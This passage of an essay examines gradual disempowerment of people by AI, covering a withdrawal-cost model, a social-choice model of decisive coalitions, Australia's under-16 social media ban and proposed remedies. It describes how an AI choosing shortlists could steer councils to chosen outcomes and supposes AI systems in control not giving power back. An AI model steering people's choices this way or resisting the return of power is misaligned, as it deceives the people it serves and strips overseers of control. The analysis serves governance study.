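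*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss inside governments. Visible crises take money and staff from long-term planning. For example, an economist who could forecast a slow-moving danger may leave because emergencies keep interrupting her work. After enough crises, the government has nobody left who could govern without AI. Rebuilding that ability would compete for money with the AI systems and the next emergency.

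Whether people can avoid lock-in therefore depends on a race between recognising the problem and the rising cost of withdrawing from AI. Let *c* be the cost of withdrawing today, *g* the rate at which it grows each year, and *W* the highest cost that people would accept. They can still withdraw for

*t* = ln(*W*/*c*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing would cost a country 1% of a year's income today.

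| Yearly growth in the cost | Years left if people would accept a cost of 10% | Years left if they would accept 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 61 |
| 10% | 24 | 31 |
| 20% | 13 | 16 |
| 40% | 7 | 9 |

People have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out before withdrawing the AI systems becomes more disruptive than they will accept. Suppose the disruption grows by 20% a year and people would accept ten times its current level. Persuading them to accept twice that would add less than four years, while halving the growth rate would add almost twelve. Keeping withdrawal easy, for example by retaining some trained staff, may therefore be more useful than issuing stronger warnings. The disruption also needn't grow forever, because good AI tutors might make it easier to retrain people.

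### A model of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from RAND, offers a way to track the loss of control before it is complete. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

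They describe three ways that people can lose influence. AI can replace people in decisions, join the group that decides, or choose which options the group sees (agenda control). A committee that decides by majority vote shows how these differ.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Only people | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
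| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Five people, with options chosen by AI | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When AI systems replace two of the five people on a committee, the remaining three can outvote them only if all three agree. Once an AI system replaces a third person, people can't pass anything without an AI system's vote. The last committee looks identical to the first, so counting votes would miss the AI's influence.

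An AI system's influence over a decision can be very large when it chooses which options people consider. Suppose a town council has ten possible uses for an empty site, and an AI system shortlists three. The councillors all rank the ten options in the same order and vote freely for the shortlisted option they rank highest. Even a shortlist drawn at random would leave out their favourite 70% of the time. If the AI knows their ranking, it can get them to choose any of their top eight options. To get the eighth, it shortlists that option with the two they rank lower. With *n* options and a shortlist of *m*, it can secure any of the top *n* − *m* + 1.

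This could matter even if the AI has no hidden aim, because it might leave out options that are hard to cost. The problem isn't new, since civil servants have always drafted options for ministers, but ministers can question and replace their officials, and different offices employ different people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few AI models could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, with less transparency and democratic oversight. If thousands of councils used the same model, it might leave the same kinds of option off all their lists.

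People can protect themselves from agenda control by adding options or asking what the AI left out. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it offered. He suggests watching for three warning signs:

- People override AI recommendations less often.
- They have less time and room to make decisions.
- A system that handled one task now has authority over many.

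Each sign can have more than one explanation. If the override rate falls from 10% to 1%, the AI may have improved, or people may have stopped checking. An office could find out which by planting a few errors among the recommendations. If staff caught nine in ten of these errors one year and four in ten the next, better AI wouldn't explain the drop.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition need not be AI, since a human dictator would fit the description too. The mathematics doesn't show that people couldn't recover. Boudreaux gives separate reasons to think they couldn't: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost their skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. The first reason doesn't apply to corrigible systems, which would give power back, but the other two could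 apply even to perfectly obedient software.

### How long it took to restrict social media

Social media provides a partial test of whether people correct a slow problem. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" among teenagers. In 2024 Australia passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. A child who was ten at the time of the warning was 24 by then. Some of this delay was reasonable, because the evidence of harm was uncertain and researchers still disagree about it. But the delay also shows that a democracy can take more than a decade to restrict even something it depends on very little.

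The law applies to platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and doesn't punish children or their parents. Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 and another 310,000 by early March, according to Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*. These figures overstate the effect because many children have several accounts and some opened new ones.

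The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is following the same families for two years. The first results compare surveys from before the law took effect with answers from 803 children about three months after. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the figures for accounts and overall use, and Enikos.gr's *Αυστραλία* gives the figures for daily use.

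| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used one every day or more often | About 60% | About 58% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. More than 65% of the children said the law had made no difference to their lives. The children spent about as much time as before on sport, music and seeing friends, and used messaging and gaming services more. Parents became less aware of what their children were doing online, GDN Online reports.

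About half of the children who kept accounts said the platforms had never checked their age. Weak enforcement may have undermined one of the main advantages of a ban, which is that it can get everyone to leave together. The experiment with college students suggests that some young people would gladly leave if everyone else did, but four in five children still use the platforms, so each of them has a reason to stay.

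The government has since given the regulator power to demand documents and question employees, and doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million (about US$75 million). The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that in October 2026 the communications minister said she expected legal action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Opponents are challenging the age rule in court, with hearings due in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*.

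Governments and courts have begun to address the platforms' design as well. In March 2026, Australia added features such as endless scrolling and visible "likes" to its legal definition of the services covered. That same week, a US jury found Meta and Google liable for the addictive features of their platforms. The verdict may encourage companies to redesign their products, but it came years after most of the features had spread and doesn't itself reduce anyone's use.

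Three months is a short time to judge Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. The regulator compares it with compulsory seatbelts in the 1970s, which people also said couldn't work, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*. The comparison may prove right, but leaving a social network is easier when friends leave too, and a seatbelt's protection doesn't depend on whether a driver's friends wear one.

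Australia's experience is partly encouraging because the platforms, after almost two decades of growth, couldn't stop the government from restricting them. The government didn't depend on them to pass laws or collect taxes. But the law affects only children, whose absence costs the economy little, and it leaves publishers and politicians reliant on feeds. In the invented example of withdrawing from AI, a fourteen-year delay would be short enough if the cost grew by 10% a year, but too long if it grew by 20% and people would accept only a cost of 10%.

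### Remedies proposed for AI

The easiest first step is to measure human influence. RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, before institutions start using it. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to humans. A benefits office could do this by processing claims without AI for one day every three months. If it managed 80% of its normal work the first time and 30% two years later, its managers would know how fast it was losing its ability to work without AI. Some claimants would wait longer on those days.

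People can measure a problem without acting on it, though. Scientists have tracked carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and emissions have risen for most of that time. Moon and Boudreaux therefore suggest minimum levels of human participation in decisions about government, military force and critical infrastructure. Sahoo would go further and require people to deliberate over the most important choices even if AI could choose better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead, and he accepts that these measures would be inefficient.

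Such rules can have little effect if officials approve whatever a machine recommends. A narrower rule would let AI make routine decisions but reserve for people any decision that gives AI new authority or makes its authority harder to withdraw. People would also need to see the rejected options, or AI could steer their decisions by choosing which options to present. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes starting earlier, by treating choices made during an AI system's development as collective decisions, and uses social choice theory to compare ways of making them. This is a first step towards public control, but developers would still have to agree to be bound by the result, or governments would have to make them.

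Redistributing capital would address a different weakness, because people with an income of their own can afford to refuse a bad arrangement. Alaska's experience suggests that permanent shares would be safer than a yearly payment. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision. Giving people shares would also be easier while governments still need workers and their taxes. But owning capital wouldn't stop people from delegating every decision to AI.

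AI assistants that represent citizens could help with some of those decisions. Tech Policy Press' *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* argues for assistants that faithfully serve their users and negotiate with one another on their behalf. An assistant could read a planning proposal that its user has no time to read and point out the seven options missing from the shortlist. This would make agenda control much harder to hide. Assistants would help less if the council and its citizens used the same model, since both might then overlook the same options, or if the company supplying the assistant had an interest in the outcome. Citizens would therefore need a choice of suppliers and some way to check whose interests an assistant serves.

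Mowshowitz is much less hopeful. He knows of no good proposed solution to gradual disempowerment and finds all the known options horrible. In Sahoo's simulation, standard safeguards such as a right to contest decisions only delay the point at which people can no longer recover, from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures depend on his assumption about how quickly people's abilities decline, so they aren't a forecast. Even if he is right that such safeguards only delay that point, another ten years could be very valuable. Davidson expects AI to speed up alignment research enormously, and Australia took more than ten years to act on a warning about Facebook.
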